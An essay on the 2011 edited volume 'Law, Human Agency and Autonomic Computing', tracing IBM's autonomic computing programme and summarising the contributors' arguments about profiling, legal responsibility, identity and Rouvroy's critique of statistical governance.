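# "Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing" (2011), edited by Mireille Hildebrandt and Antoinette Rouvroy

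## Autonomic computing and the making of the book, 2001 to 2011

*Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* is a collection of essays by philosophers of law and philosophers of technology. Two legal scholars, Mireille Hildebrandt and Antoinette Rouvroy, edited it, and Routledge published it in April 2011. The contributors ask what happens to human agency, the capacity to act for reasons and to answer for what one does, when computer systems run themselves and adjust people's surroundings without asking anyone first. The question matters to lawyers because much of law rests on the assumption that people have this capacity. Routledge's description of the book also raises the possibility that people never had quite the kind of agency assumed in law, and that the new systems merely reveal this.

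### IBM's programme

Autonomic computing began as an answer to a shortage of technicians. Paul Horn, then IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced the idea in a speech at Harvard in March 2001 and made the full case that October in IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing*. Horn argued that the industry's success had made its products unmanageable. Some operating environments had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers, and a single server could have hundreds of possible configurations. By some estimates, a world with a billion people online would need over 200 million technical staff. Horn thought that hiring them would still not be enough, because decisions increasingly had to be made faster than any human could make them.

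The remedy was to build computers that look after themselves, which Horn modelled on the body's autonomic nervous system. That system sets the heart rate, adjusts the pupils and keeps body temperature steady, so someone running for a train does not have to work out how fast to breathe. Horn hoped that customers would think about their computers "about as often as they think about the beating of their hearts".

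The programme's best-known technical outline is *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003). It describes systems that manage themselves once an administrator has given them high-level objectives. Such systems would configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves. In one example, an upgrade to an accounting system brings in five new software modules, and within minutes automatic tests find wrong output in three of them. The system reverts to its old version. A diagnostic program then analyses the log files and the links between modules, infers which of the three caused the errors, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the module.

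Kephart and Chess expected the change to be gradual. Software would at first only gather information for administrators, then suggest courses of action, and later take the lower-level decisions itself. People would still set the system's goals.

### The control loop

The basic unit in this design pairs something that needs managing, such as a database, a printer or a server, with an "autonomic manager", a program that watches it and makes adjustments by repeating four steps. Telford (2004) explained the steps in *The Autonomic Computing Architecture*, a presentation for IBM. The manager monitors the system by collecting details and sorting them into situations that need a closer look. It analyses those situations to determine whether anything should change, plans by creating or selecting a way to make the change, and then executes the plan. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge,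 which includes the policies that people have written.

In an invented example, an online shop runs four servers, each able to handle 500 requests a second. Its administrator has written one policy, which is to keep the average load at or below 80 per cent using as few servers as possible. One evening the shop receives 1,740 requests a second.

- Monitor: the manager counts 1,740 requests across four servers, or 435 each, which is a load of 87 per cent.
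- Analyse: 87 is above 80, so something has to change.
- Plan: at 80 per cent load a server carries 400 requests. Dividing 1,740 by 400 gives 4.35, so the shop needs five servers.
- Execute: the manager starts a fifth server. Each now carries 348 requests, a load of about 70 per cent.

The shared knowledge here is the capacity figure, the policy and a record of past evenings. The manager could use that record to start the extra server before the next rush. By midnight traffic has dropped to 1,100 requests a second, which three servers can handle, so the manager switches two off, again without anyone at the shop intervening.

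If the administrator had typed 8 per cent instead of 80, each server could have carried only 40 requests, and the manager would have tried to run 44 servers at the evening peak. Kephart and Chess warned that self-management would reduce human error in general but greatly magnify any error people made in stating the goals, and that such errors would be very hard to trace. Self-management would also magnify any change an attacker made to the goals.

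The shop's rule is very simple. Parashar and Hariri (2005), in *Autonomic Computing*, an overview for computer scientists, distinguish two loops. A local loop matches known conditions to preset responses, as the shop's manager does. A global loop takes over when the local one can no longer keep performance within its limits, and gives the system a new pattern of behaviour, which may come from machine learning or from a person. The global loop is the one that should worry lawyers, because the system may end up following a rule that no person wrote.

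### Eight properties

Parashar and Hariri credit Horn's manifesto with a list of eight defining characteristics. In plain words:

1. Self-awareness: the system has information about its own state and behaviour.
2. Self-configuration: it sets itself up, and changes the set-up as conditions vary.
3. Self-optimisation: it detects poor performance and improves on it.
4. Self-healing: it detects faults, recovers from them and keeps running.
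5. Self-protection: it detects attacks from inside or outside and maintains its own security.
6. Context-awareness: it registers the conditions around it and reacts when they change.
7. Openness: it works across different makes of hardware and software, using open standards.
8. Anticipation: as far as possible it predicts its own needs and those of its surroundings, and acts ahead of them.

Don Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, reproduces the list in the first chapter of *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing*, but doubts that anything matching it exists. In 2005 the engineers Parashar and Hariri pointed to projects with some of the properties, including a version of IBM's DB2 database that worked out its own indexes and monitored its own health, but they called autonomic behaviour across a whole system an open challenge.

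### From servers to people

Most of the list concerns machines and their upkeep, but context-awareness and anticipation also concern people, because a computer's context usually includes its user. Horn had already written in his manifesto that systems would have to become aware of a user's actions and work out the best response. His examples were mild: a phone that shows the address of the nearest bank instead of a full web page, or a salesperson who hears of a change in costs while still writing the proposal. But the ultimate goal was to close the gap between what customers want and what their computers do "without involving the user in that implementation".

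Horn denied that such a system would dictate anyone's needs. IBM meant the computer to prepare and leave the decision to the user, which Horn compared to the body's response to danger. Adrenaline readies the muscles before a person is aware of the threat, but the person still chooses whether to fight or run.

That division of labour is harder to keep up outside the data centre. In ambient intelligence, sensors and computers built into the surroundings adapt to people without waiting for instructions. A house might set its own lights and heating, or a shop might change its displays according to who walks in. The online shop's administrator wrote the goal down, but the house may have no written goal, in which case the system has to infer what the occupants want from what they do.

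The inference comes from profiling, which sorts people by statistical patterns in data to predict or influence what they will do. Suppose the records of several thousand households show that people who come home after nine and leave the lights low are usually in bed within an hour. A heating system can then turn itself down for a tenant who has never expressed a preference. The manager follows the same steps as in the server room (monitor, analyse, plan, execute), but it now manages a room with a person in it. The tenant may welcome the saving, or may have been about to stay up reading. Either way, the system adjusts the heating before the tenant makes any decision about it, and the tenant may never notice.

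Hildebrandt (2009), in *Who is Profiling Who?*, called this "autonomic profiling" and argued that data protection law was an inadequate response to it. That law covers personal data, and she warned against reducing privacy to hiding such data. The heating example suggests why, since the pattern came from other people's records and only two facts about the tenant were needed to apply it. The system could still make the prediction about a tenant who hid nearly everything else.

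The software might also act in a person's name. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, described "digital butlers" that would make trivial decisions for people, order the goods they presumably prefer, and negotiate with the suppliers' software agents. A digital butler could conclude a contract or wrong someone, and the law would attribute the act to the butler's owner, since the program has no legal standing. FIDIS asked who would be to blame if the butler's software were autonomic and had reprogrammed itself in ways its makers could not predict.

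### What the law presupposes

Lawyers use the term "legal subject" for the person as law sees them, someone who has rights and duties and can answer for their acts. Several familiar rules make little sense without a legal subject. A criminal court generally considers whether the accused meant to do what they did. A contract binds because the parties agreed to it, and consent to the use of one's data counts only if the person could have refused. Rights also need somebody to claim them. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) defends the general point that an account of agency informs legal regulation, and considers whether such agency can persist where technology rather than law manages what people do.

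Self-managing systems challenge this picture in two ways. First, they make it harder to link an act to somebody who can answer for it. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2009), in *Bridging the Accountability Gap*, a report for FIDIS, observed that software agents and robots operate at a growing distance from the people they act for, and considered giving such entities legal rights as one way to close the gap. Second, if a person's surroundings respond to a prediction before the person has formed an intention, it becomes less clear how far what follows is that person's own doing. New liability rules might deal with a bad contract made by a software agent, but they would do little about this second problem, which is the more philosophical one.

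IBM's glossary defines "autonomic" as acting or occurring involuntarily, like a reflex. "Autonomous", in the tradition that runs from Immanuel Kant, describes someone who acts on laws they give themselves. An autonomic system is valuable because nobody has to deliberate, whereas the legal subject is, more or less by definition, someone who can. Kephart and Chess had invited the legal profession to help with problems of electronic commerce between organisations and across borders. Hildebrandt and Rouvroy wanted to address much more fundamental questions.

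### The editors and their book

Hildebrandt had previously worked on profiling and the accountability of software agents, and her later work remains closely related to both. Her later book, *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, is about technologies that predict and pre-empt everyday behaviour. Rouvroy had worked on genetics before turning to data mining and ambient intelligence. According to a Council of Europe profile, her *Human Genes and Neoliberal Governance* (2007) drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to examine how an over-emphasis on predictive genetics and a neo-liberal approach to government reinforced each other. Rouvroy and Poullet (2009) argued that privacy is essentially a legal instrument for fostering people's "autonomic capabilities". They meant something like the power to direct one's own life, which is nearly the opposite of what IBM meant by "autonomic".

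The book began with a panel on autonomic computing, human identity and legal subjectivity, which the two editors hosted on 16 January 2009 at the Computers, Privacy & Data Protection meeting in Brussels. Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information, was one of the speakers. By April 2010 Hildebrandt and Rouvroy (2010) had announced a volume called *The Philosophy of Law Meets the Philosophy of Technology*, with a subtitle about autonomic computing and changes in human agency. They gave 30 June 2010 as the publication date and named thirteen contributors, including Capurro.

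The book came out later than planned, and its contents changed. The bookseller Wildy still lists what is evidently an earlier plan, with thirteen chapters, including an opening essay by both editors on "the virtual dimension of human agency" and a ninth chapter by Capurro. Routledge published the hardback on 12 April 2011 with the announced title as its subtitle and without a chapter by Capurro. His paper, *Toward a Comparative Theory of Agents* (Capurro 2012), appeared the following year in the journal *AI & Society*. It compares Aristotle's and Kant's ideas of an agent with the artificial agents of computing and biotechnology, and takes its questions from Hyo Yoon Kang, who wrote for the book.

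Routledge describes the book's aim as a dialogue between philosophers of law and philosophers of technology, in which autonomic computing and ambient intelligence are the occasion for "a reassessment of the most basic concepts of law". The book is a little over 220 pages long and has a foreword by Ian Kerr, an introduction by Hildebrandt titled "A multifocal view of human agency in the era of autonomic computing", eleven chapters and an epilogue.

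The book opens with chapters by philosophers of technology. Ihde's comes first, followed by Peter-Paul Verbeek's on human autonomy and Jos de Mul and Bibi van den Berg's on what they call remote control. Roger Brownsword then writes on delegation and responsibility, Massimo Durante on identity, and Kang on genomic data and the body. In the seventh chapter, *Technology, Virtuality and Utopia*, Rouvroy discusses how an increasingly statistical way of governing affects the human subject. Hildebrandt writes next on the preconditions of criminal accountability, and Jannis Kallinikos on technology and accountability. Stefano Rodotà then writes on machines and identity, and Paul Mathias replies to him. Rouvroy closes the book with a six-page epilogue on human agency as "recalcitrance", a person's capacity to resist or fail to conform.

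## The 2011 essays on agency, identity and responsibility

The contributors disagree about whether self-managing systems threaten human agency. The philosophers of technology who open the book mostly doubt it, because they think either that no such systems exist or that technology has always shaped what people do. Most of the later writers see a danger, some to people's capacity to answer for their acts and others to people's control over their own identity.

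### The fly and the fantasy

Ihde opens *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* with an example from the men's toilets at Amsterdam airport, where designers had the image of a fly etched into each urinal, just above the drain. Men like to aim at targets, and spillage reportedly fell by 80 per cent. Ihde found the example in *Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein. It delighted him because he had long used the word "nudge" for the way a technology can shift what people do without determining it.

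Ihde calls autonomic computing a "technofantasy" because it does not exist yet and may never exist. He argues that nobody can sensibly compare it with the fly in the urinal, which exists, costs little and seems to work. He finds the eight properties on IBM's list familiar, because an earlier generation of engineers made similar promises about artificial intelligence.

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of that field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. RAND, a research institute that had funded some of the work, grew worried and commissioned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to examine it. Dreyfus titled his report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence".

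Ihde sees the same habit in the promises once made for DDT, nuclear power and the green revolution in farming. Enthusiasts overlooked that insects would become resistant, that reactors would need back-up safety systems and waste stores, and that poorer countries could not afford the fertiliser and machinery. He considers predictions of disaster just as exaggerated, so his argument also counts against anyone who expects autonomic computing to dissolve the legal subject.

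The other historical case is the diesel engine, which Ihde takes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Rudolf Diesel began with a patent and a book describing a perfect engine that followed Sadi Carnot's thermodynamic theory. But fuel and air had to mix in a fraction of a second, and the solution, compressed air, required huge pumps and extra cylinders. This made the engine large, expensive and less like the one he had patented. A working version appeared in 1897, but it kept stalling and breaking apart. The licensees asked for their money back, and by 1899 Diesel was bankrupt and had suffered a nervous breakdown. Other engineers kept working on the design, but the German firm MAN could not sell a diesel engine that a customer could simply buy and run until around 1908, when the patent expired.

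Simon's mistaken predictions are weak evidence that a machine cannot be built. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted it (though Ihde thinks people have badly misunderstood that match), and computers have since proved important theorems. Simon was wrong about the date. Diesel's story is more useful because his engine was built, but in a form he had not described. If autonomic computing develops in the same way, lawyers may still have a machine to prepare for, but it will not be the one in IBM's manifesto.

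Ihde also mentions the urinal's automatic sensors, which get less attention than the fly. They trigger a flush that uses little water, and Ihde calls this more "autonomic" than the fly because the user doesn't deal with it directly. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2012), reviewing the book for the *Netherlands Journal of Legal Philosophy*, finds in Ihde's chapter a "double hermeneutic", meaning that interpretation runs in both directions. The technology is built on a guess about how people will behave, and people try to work out what it is meant to make them do. A man can work this out for the fly and aim elsewhere if he likes, but he is unlikely to do so for the sensor because he may not know it is there. The flush hardly matters to anyone's agency, but a system that managed a person's home or job in the same unnoticed way might.

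### People who were never without technology

Verbeek's reason for doubting the threat would hold even if autonomic computing worked perfectly. In *Subject to technology*, Verbeek (2011) asks what ethics should look like if people and technology are too closely interwoven to define separately. The question draws on technological mediation, the view that technologies help shape how people perceive and act. Verbeek's best-known example, from other work, is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan can present the fetus as a patient and give its parents a decision they would not otherwise face, perhaps about a disorder that earlier generations would have discovered only at birth.

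On this view there is no purely human agent for autonomic computing to displace, so freedom has to mean something other than being left alone by outside influences. *Performing askēsis with technology. Interaction with healthcare innovations* quotes Verbeek's version of an idea from Michel Foucault's late work, that freedom "is not the absence of factors that steer and shape the subject". It depends instead on how people relate to those factors. This is a reasonable account of the scan, which parents can discuss, distrust or decline. It is harder to apply to a house that adjusts itself without the occupants noticing, since they cannot take a stance towards an influence they are unaware of.

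According to Coeckelbergh, De Mul and van den Berg argue in *Remote control* (2011) that human action has always been "remote controlled" to some extent, in that something outside the person steers it. If so, autonomic computing adds one more form of remote control to the many that already exist.

It may still be a different sort of control, and de Mul had already worked out a way of telling the sorts apart. De Mul (2010), in *Moral Machines*, distinguishes three stages in which people hand moral agency over to machines. A car can illustrate each of them:

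- Designers build a value into an artefact. The car sounds a buzzer until the driver fastens the seat belt.
- People delegate the means. The driver chooses a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and leaves the braking to the car.
- People delegate the goals as well. The car infers from the steering that the driver is tired, decides that rest matters more than arriving on time, and pulls over.

IBM's server room belongs to the second stage, because an administrator sets the goals. Ambient intelligence reaches the third whenever a system has to guess from a profile what people want. De Mul argues that this outsourcing does not necessarily undermine moral autonomy and might even enhance it. This is plausible in the case of the tired driver, because most people, when wide awake, would say they do not want to drive half asleep, so the car is enforcing the driver's own judgement. It is less plausible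 if an insurance company chose the car's goal.

### Answering for an act

Verbeek, de Mul and van den Berg describe how people come to act, whereas a criminal court decides whether a particular person can be held responsible for a particular act. Both questions concern "agency", but answering one does not answer the other. A driver whose sense of speed comes almost entirely from the dashboard can still be guilty of speeding. One can therefore accept the whole theory of mediation and still have legal reasons to worry about autonomic computing.

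Brownsword begins from the legal side. In *Autonomy, delegation, and responsibility*, by Coeckelbergh's account, Brownsword wants to get the ideas of autonomy and responsibility clear first, and defends the idea of a "community of rights". In Brownsword's wider work this is a society whose members accept that every agent has rights to the things that make action possible. The argument for it comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth and goes roughly as follows:

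1. Anyone who acts has some purpose, and thinks it worth pursuing.
2. Nobody can pursue any purpose without a degree of freedom and basic well-being.
3. So every agent has to claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. The only ground for the claim is that the claimant is an agent, so consistency requires granting the same right to all other agents.

Critics have long attacked the third step, since needing something does not obviously give a person a right to it. If the argument works, it gives a fairly clear test for delegation. Handing a task to a machine would be wrong if it damaged somebody's freedom or well-being, but not merely because a machine now did the job. The theory also gives lawyers a reason to resist the suggestion that agency was always an illusion, because anyone who suggests this is acting for a purpose.

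Hildebrandt asks what criminal law in particular requires of a person. In an earlier article on ambient intelligence and criminal liability, Hildebrandt (2008) had argued that lawyers should study "technological normativity", or how devices themselves induce or prevent behaviour, and compare it with how legal rules do so. A driver can ignore a speed limit on a sign and argue about it in court afterwards, but can do neither with a limiter in the engine. Hildebrandt wrote in the same article that criminal liability depends on a concept of agency tied to individual freedom, intentional action and individual accountability. Democracy depends on the same concept, because citizens have to deliberate and take part. A technology that weakened agency would therefore damage democracy as well as the criminal courts.

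Hildebrandt's chapter in the 2011 book, *Autonomic and autonomous thinking as preconditions for criminal liability*, applies the contrast between autonomic reflex and autonomous deliberation to human thinking. People can examine their autonomous thinking and defend it as their own. Hildebrandt treats autonomic thinking as part of the person too, remarking that people are their autonomic nervous system rather than merely having one. IBM misses this when its comparison presents the system as a servant that frees its owner for better things.

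Three invented collisions show what the distinction does. In each of them a car hits a cyclist.

- A wasp flies into the driver's eye, the driver's arm jerks, and the car swerves.
- An experienced driver overtakes too closely out of habit, while thinking about dinner.
- The car's collision-avoidance software swerves around a dog before the driver has noticed the dog.

None of these drivers deliberated. Courts would probably not count the jerk of the arm as the driver's act, but they would hold the daydreamer responsible, because the daydreamer could have paid attention. So criminal law requires someone who could have stepped in, and who can afterwards recognise the act as their own and explain it, even if there was no conscious thought behind every movement.

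The driver in the third car had no chance to step in. A prosecutor would normally have to show a guilty act (*actus reus*) and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), and both are hard to find at the moment of the swerve. The driver might have been at fault earlier, for example by ignoring an instruction to have the software repaired. Jeanne Gaakeer, in *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things*, points out that deciding on intent or negligence always means interpreting the whole situation. Gaakeer expects this to be even harder when the car is a robot than after an ordinary traffic accident.

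Punishing the car instead would not help much. Hildebrandt returned to that possibility in *Eccentric positionality as a precondition for the criminal liability of artificial life forms* (2014). "Eccentric positionality" is the German philosopher Helmuth Plessner's term for the human ability to look at oneself as if from outside. A machine would need this ability before blaming it made sense, and software that simply monitors, analyses, plans and executes lacks it.

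The swerving car leaves a gap in responsibility on one occasion. Coeckelbergh points to a slower danger, raised in Hildebrandt's chapter, that autonomic computing might wear away people's capacity for autonomous action, for instance because they no longer know what is going on around them. Kallinikos (2011), in *Technology and accountability*, finds the effect ambiguous, since data processing may just as well enlarge that capacity. The same sensors that allow a car to swerve by itself could show the driver a cyclist in the blind spot, giving the driver a choice that did not exist before.

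Kallinikos is surely right that the effect can go either way. Much depends on whether the system informs people before they act or acts in their place, but even this test is imperfect, because drivers who rely on a warning light may stop checking their mirrors. Only experiments with drivers can show how often that happens.

### Traces and bodies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how some writers have responded to such difficulties by reconsidering what moral agency is, and others by rethinking responsibility. Durante (2011) does some of both in *Rethinking Human Identity in the Age of Autonomic Computing*. He starts from the fact that humans and software agents now interact constantly online. People often cannot tell whom they are dealing with, who is passing on their data or who is accountable for what, so a lawyer can no longer begin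 with an identified person and ask what that person did.

Durante proposes starting with the trace, the record left by anything that acts in a network, human or artificial. Durante argues that lawyers can reconstruct identity and legal subjectivity from these records. The trace, rather than the classical idea of the subject, would serve as the "centre of imputation", the point to which the law attributes an act. After the third collision, for example, investigators would have the time at which the sensors registered the dog, the software version, the date of its last update and the position of the driver's hands. They would follow these records back to whoever should answer for the collision.

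The records may show that an update caused the swerve, but they cannot show whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner who installed the update ought to be blamed. The court needs a rule to decide that, and a rule about blame can apply only to somebody who can be blamed. The essays contradict one another on this point. The members of Brownsword's community hold rights because they are agents, and a trace cannot hold a right or refuse consent. Durante's proposal works better as a way to find the responsible party than as a replacement for one.

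Kang's essay, subtitled "the case for embodiment", approaches the problem through genomic data. Coeckelbergh groups it with Durante's chapter and Rouvroy's *Technology, virtuality and utopia* as an attack on the Cartesian subject, the self that René Descartes pictured as a mind distinct from its body. Genomic data are a good test of that picture because a genome comes from one person's body, but once sequenced it becomes a file that a program can compare with thousands of others to make a prediction about that body. Someone who thinks of the self as a mind with some data attached will find it hard to say what is wrong when the file reaches people who shouldn't have it. Kang and Durante both reject the Cartesian subject, but Kang's emphasis on the body is nearly the opposite of Durante's on the trace, which is useful to investigators because it remains after the body that left it has gone.

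### Identities that machines keep up to date

Stefano Rodotà's *Of Machines and Men* gives the book's most detailed account of what might go wrong. Rodotà, an Italian jurist who had headed his country's data protection authority, fears that autonomic computing could finally separate identity from autonomy. He describes a system that "captures" a person's identity at a given time, with all its features and needs, then adapts it to changing circumstances using statistical estimates of what the person would have decided. The person makes none of these decisions and may not know they are being made.

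Suppose a digital butler learns in January what a household eats, then skilfully adjusts the weekly order as prices and the weather change. A visit to the butcher in March might have led one member of the household to give up meat, but that person no longer goes. The butler keeps adapting its orders to the identity it learned in January. Rodotà calls this a functional replacement for autonomy and suspects that it discourages people from changing. He also wonders whether such systems anticipate the future or merely project the past.

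Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already gave Europeans a partial defence, the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Rodotà thinks profiling had weakened this right, because sorting people into categories can constrain them more than a formal decision and may happen before anyone makes one. Some American lawyers had replied that a human is always involved, since humans write the software and choose which matches count. Rodotà first responds that the keenest supporters of this view prioritise markets and security, which addresses their motives rather than their argument. His better response is that whoever builds the profile may have quite different interests from the person it describes.

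Rodotà proposes practical remedies. People should be able to learn the logic behind an automated decision, and bodies resembling trade unions should be able to ask on their behalf, because individuals rarely have the power or patience to do so themselves. Data should be kept only for a limited time, and any implant in the body should be reversible. Above all, people should have a right "to make silent the chip", a general freedom to disconnect. Rodotà illustrates the need for this right with the case of a Californian primary school that made pupils wear radio tags so that staff could follow their movements, which led one girl to tell her parents that she did not want to become "a packet of cereals".

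These arguments do not depend on a human subject untouched by machines. Rodotà admires a 2008 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let North Rhine-Westphalia's intelligence service search computers secretly. The court recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, including laptops and mobile phones. Rodotà reads the ruling as protecting the person and the device as a single entity. This is close to Verbeek's view of people and technology, but Rodotà concludes that the law should defend people's control of their devices all the more firmly.

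Rodotà conflicts more sharply with Ihde. Rodotà writes that autonomic computing is already setting the cultural, political and institutional agenda, while Ihde says autonomic computing does not exist. They disagree partly because Rodotà uses the term more loosely, for a whole way of collecting and acting on data. He gives real examples, including warehouse workers whose wearable computers told them which goods to fetch and by what route, and an Ohio company that had chips implanted in some of its employees. Ihde's scepticism does not apply to these cases, but they mostly involve people watching and directing other people, and no machine in them keeps anybody's identity up to date. When Rodotà wrote about machines doing that in 2011, he was forecasting, as Simon had been in 1957.

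Paul Mathias replies to Rodotà in "The BPI Nexus". According to Coeckelbergh, the chapter considers what autonomic computing does to the body, the person and identity, which are evidently the three initials in the title. Two questions about implants show how hard these are to keep apart. In a 2008 article that Rodotà quotes, Lucivero and Tamburrini ask whether someone is the same person after being connected to an artificial device, and whether the combination of the two can have rights and duties.

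De Mul thinks that machines that choose goals as well as means may enhance a person's autonomy, while Rodotà thinks they may replace it. The butler could do either. If its owner can see what it has inferred, correct it and switch it off, the owner can take back what was delegated, and Rodotà's remedies are meant to guarantee roughly this. But a right to silence the chip is useful only to people who know the chip is there, and they have less reason to find out when an autonomic system works well.

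## Rouvroy's chapter on statistical governance and the virtual self

Rodotà wanted people to keep control of their devices and their identities. In *Technology, virtuality and utopia*, Rouvroy is concerned with their "virtuality", the part of a person that is real but not yet realised, including what they could still do or become. The word has nothing to do with virtual reality. The chapter's abstract and its conclusion give the argument in outline:

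1. Security and marketing are adopting autonomic computing, which is the clearest case of an increasingly "statistical governance" of the real.
2. This way of governing changes how people become visible and intelligible. They appear as patterns in data.
3. The change affects people's virtuality, which they need in order to go on developing as individuals.
4. Virtuality also makes it possible to experience utopias, so cultural, social and political life depend on it too.
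5. A way of governing that ignores causes and tries to eliminate chance is therefore incompatible with this part of a person.

### Governing by pattern

"Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's term for the ways of reasoning and the techniques that guide people's conduct. Rouvroy's chapter defines government as "the way in which the conduct of individuals or groups might be directed", a definition quoted in *&lt;null&gt; me &lt;null&gt;* (Savaedi and Alavi Nia, 2021), an essay on the Japanese science-fiction novel *Harmony*. By this definition, a shop or an employer can govern, just as a state can.

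Foucault explained the idea in his 1978 lectures in Paris by comparing how authorities had dealt with different diseases. In a town with plague, they told people when they could go out and what they could eat, and sent inspectors to check. With smallpox in the eighteenth century, they recorded how many people caught it, at what age, how many died and how risky inoculation was. They could then try to lower the rates in the whole population without giving orders to every household.

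In *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010), Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns describe three stages in how the newer kind of government operates. Organisations first record whatever they can in digital form, including behaviour so trivial that nobody notices it, without deciding what the records are for. They then search the records for correlations (data mining). Finally, they apply the correlations to individuals (profiling).

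The article appeared a year before the book, but it twice cites a draft of Rouvroy's chapter, so each text drew on the other. It already uses the name "algorithmic governmentality", by which the idea later became known. The main claim the two texts share is that this kind of knowledge is produced without regard to causes. Eighteenth-century doctors wanted to know whether inoculation prevented smallpox, but a data miner needs only to know that two things tend to occur together, not why.

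Rouvroy gives the example of a foreigner who moves in next door to "Mister and Miss Anybody". They want to know in advance what risk the newcomer poses to their safety and tranquillity, and do not try to understand the person's life story and view of the world. Rouvroy connects this attitude with a general suspicion of narratives in a multicultural, globalised society.

Neighbours might prefer a score to a newcomer's life story, which takes several evenings to tell and which they must still decide whether to believe. Suppose a tenant-screening firm finds that people who have had four addresses in three years and use a prepaid phone are twice as likely as others to provoke noise complaints. The newcomer fits both criteria, having moved repeatedly to nurse a dying parent. The firm's score does not reflect this reason because, as Rouvroy and Berns point out, a profile assigns the same prediction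 to everyone who matches it, whatever their biography.

Rouvroy and Berns add that people sorted in this way find it hard to protest. Ethnic profiling affects people who already recognise one another as a group, but frequent movers with prepaid phones are not organised as one. They conclude that collective action against such sorting becomes unthinkable, which goes too far. Foreigners are likely to have short address histories, so the firm's criteria may pick out much the same people as an openly ethnic profile would, and those people could organise once somebody discovered the overlap.

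### What a person has not yet become

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze contrasted the virtual with the actual and held that both are real, whereas in everyday speech "virtual" means something less than real. Geoffroy (2014), in *Pharmacologie du virtuel*, illustrates Deleuze's distinction with a runner. During the race the runner's victory is virtual. It becomes actual when the runner changes from a competitor into a winner, and does not exist in finished form before then.

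Deleuze also distinguished the virtual from the possible. A possible victory is like a real one except that it has not happened, so a bookmaker can describe it beforehand and offer odds. Nobody can describe the virtual that exactly in advance, because something new comes about when it becomes actual.

The distinction matters for Rouvroy's argument because profiles assign probabilities. In *Pour une défense de l'éprouvante inopérationnalité du droit*, an article published in the same month as the book, Rouvroy (2011) links Deleuze's virtual to a contrast drawn by the sociologist Luc Boltanski. Boltanski distinguishes risk, the part of the future to which people can attach probabilities, from "radical uncertainty", which includes events that nobody had thought of. Rouvroy identifies the virtual with radical uncertainty, so even a profile that gave probabilities for ten thousand things the newcomer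 might do would not capture it.

The abstract of *Technology, virtuality and utopia* states that virtuality presupposes potentiality, which Rouvroy equates with spontaneity, and *différance*. The philosopher Jacques Derrida coined *différance* by deliberately misspelling the French word for "difference". The related verb *différer* means both "to differ" and "to defer". Derrida used the new word to describe how a sign gets its meaning from its differences from other signs, and how that meaning is never complete because later signs can alter it.

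Rouvroy applies the idea to people and explains it as "being over time". The newcomer's four moves might have looked like restlessness at the time, but ten years later, after training as a nurse, the newcomer might describe them as the start of a career. The score could not have included that description, because it was not yet true.

Rouvroy's article from the same month develops this idea for the law. Rouvroy argues that people gain authorship of their lives less by forming intentions beforehand than by explaining afterwards what they did or failed to do. The article explicitly does not aim to save a "mythical" subject who is free, rational and in full control. Verbeek's objection that people were never without technology does little to weaken this argument, since it does not depend on a self untouched by technology.

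The utopias in the title also come from Foucault. In a 1967 lecture to architects, he described utopias as sites with no real place that show a society perfected or turned upside down. He used the word heterotopias for real places that stand apart from ordinary life, such as cemeteries, theatres and ships. Rouvroy seems to think that only people who are not wholly defined by what they are now can imagine a different society. When the mill owner Robert Owen called for an eight-hour working day in 1817, even his own mill did not have one, and no one would have got the idea from records of past working hours.

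This is the weakest step in the argument. Tommaso Campanella wrote *The City of the Sun*, one of the most famous utopias, in a Naples prison in 1602, so close control over a person's life does not always stop utopian thinking and may even provoke it. Rouvroy could reply that Campanella knew he was in prison, whereas statistical governance gets much of its strength from seeming harmless. Rouvroy and Berns stress that it gives few orders and appears to follow what people already do. That would explain why people fail to resist it, but it would not show that they can no longer imagine anything else.

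### Prediction and pre-emption

Rouvroy concludes that the virtual dimension of personality is "constitutive of subjectivity itself" and that it is incompatible with putting into practice a depoliticised, statistical way of governing that is "chiefly oriented towards the annihilation of contingency". Contingency here means that things could turn out otherwise.

A prediction removes contingency only when someone acts on it. If the screening firm calculates the newcomer's score and nobody looks at it, the newcomer can do everything they could have done before. They lose something only when a landlord turns them away. Rouvroy and Berns likewise attribute the real effects of power to pre-emption, which means acting in advance so that some things a person might do can never happen.

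In an autonomic system, though, there is hardly any gap between predicting and acting. The heating system in the tenant's flat goes from analysis to execution without anyone's approval. Among neighbours, a prediction can also do damage even if nobody makes a decision. People who have seen the score may not invite the newcomer in, and so never hear the story that would have changed their minds.

Pre-emption also removes the evidence needed to check the prediction that justified it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm for flats, and 40 of them would cause serious trouble. The firm rejects 100 applicants, including 25 of the 40. It has prevented 25 cases of trouble and shut out 75 people for things they would never have done. Nobody can tell the two groups apart afterwards, because none of the 100 moved in. Rouvroy and Berns describe this as a reality that is confirmed only by not happening.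 The firm could partly solve the problem by accepting a random sample of the people it meant to reject and seeing how they behaved, but only if it cared enough about its mistakes to pay for the test.

The 75 lose their flats even though the predictions about them were wrong, so governing this way does not require accuracy. In *The end(s) of critique*, Rouvroy (2013) called the validity of such predictions "not really crucial". By then she was asking what people give up when algorithms spare them the work of interpreting and judging. Validity matters more to the 2011 argument, because a firm with a poor model treats many people unfairly but removes little of the contingency in the world.

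Pre-emption does not always leave people with fewer possibilities, either. A doctor who predicts a stroke and prescribes a drug to prevent it closes off one future for the patient but keeps many others open. A lock stops a burglar, and few people would say it harms the burglar's personality. If Rouvroy objected to all pre-emption, her objection would also apply to the drug and the lock.

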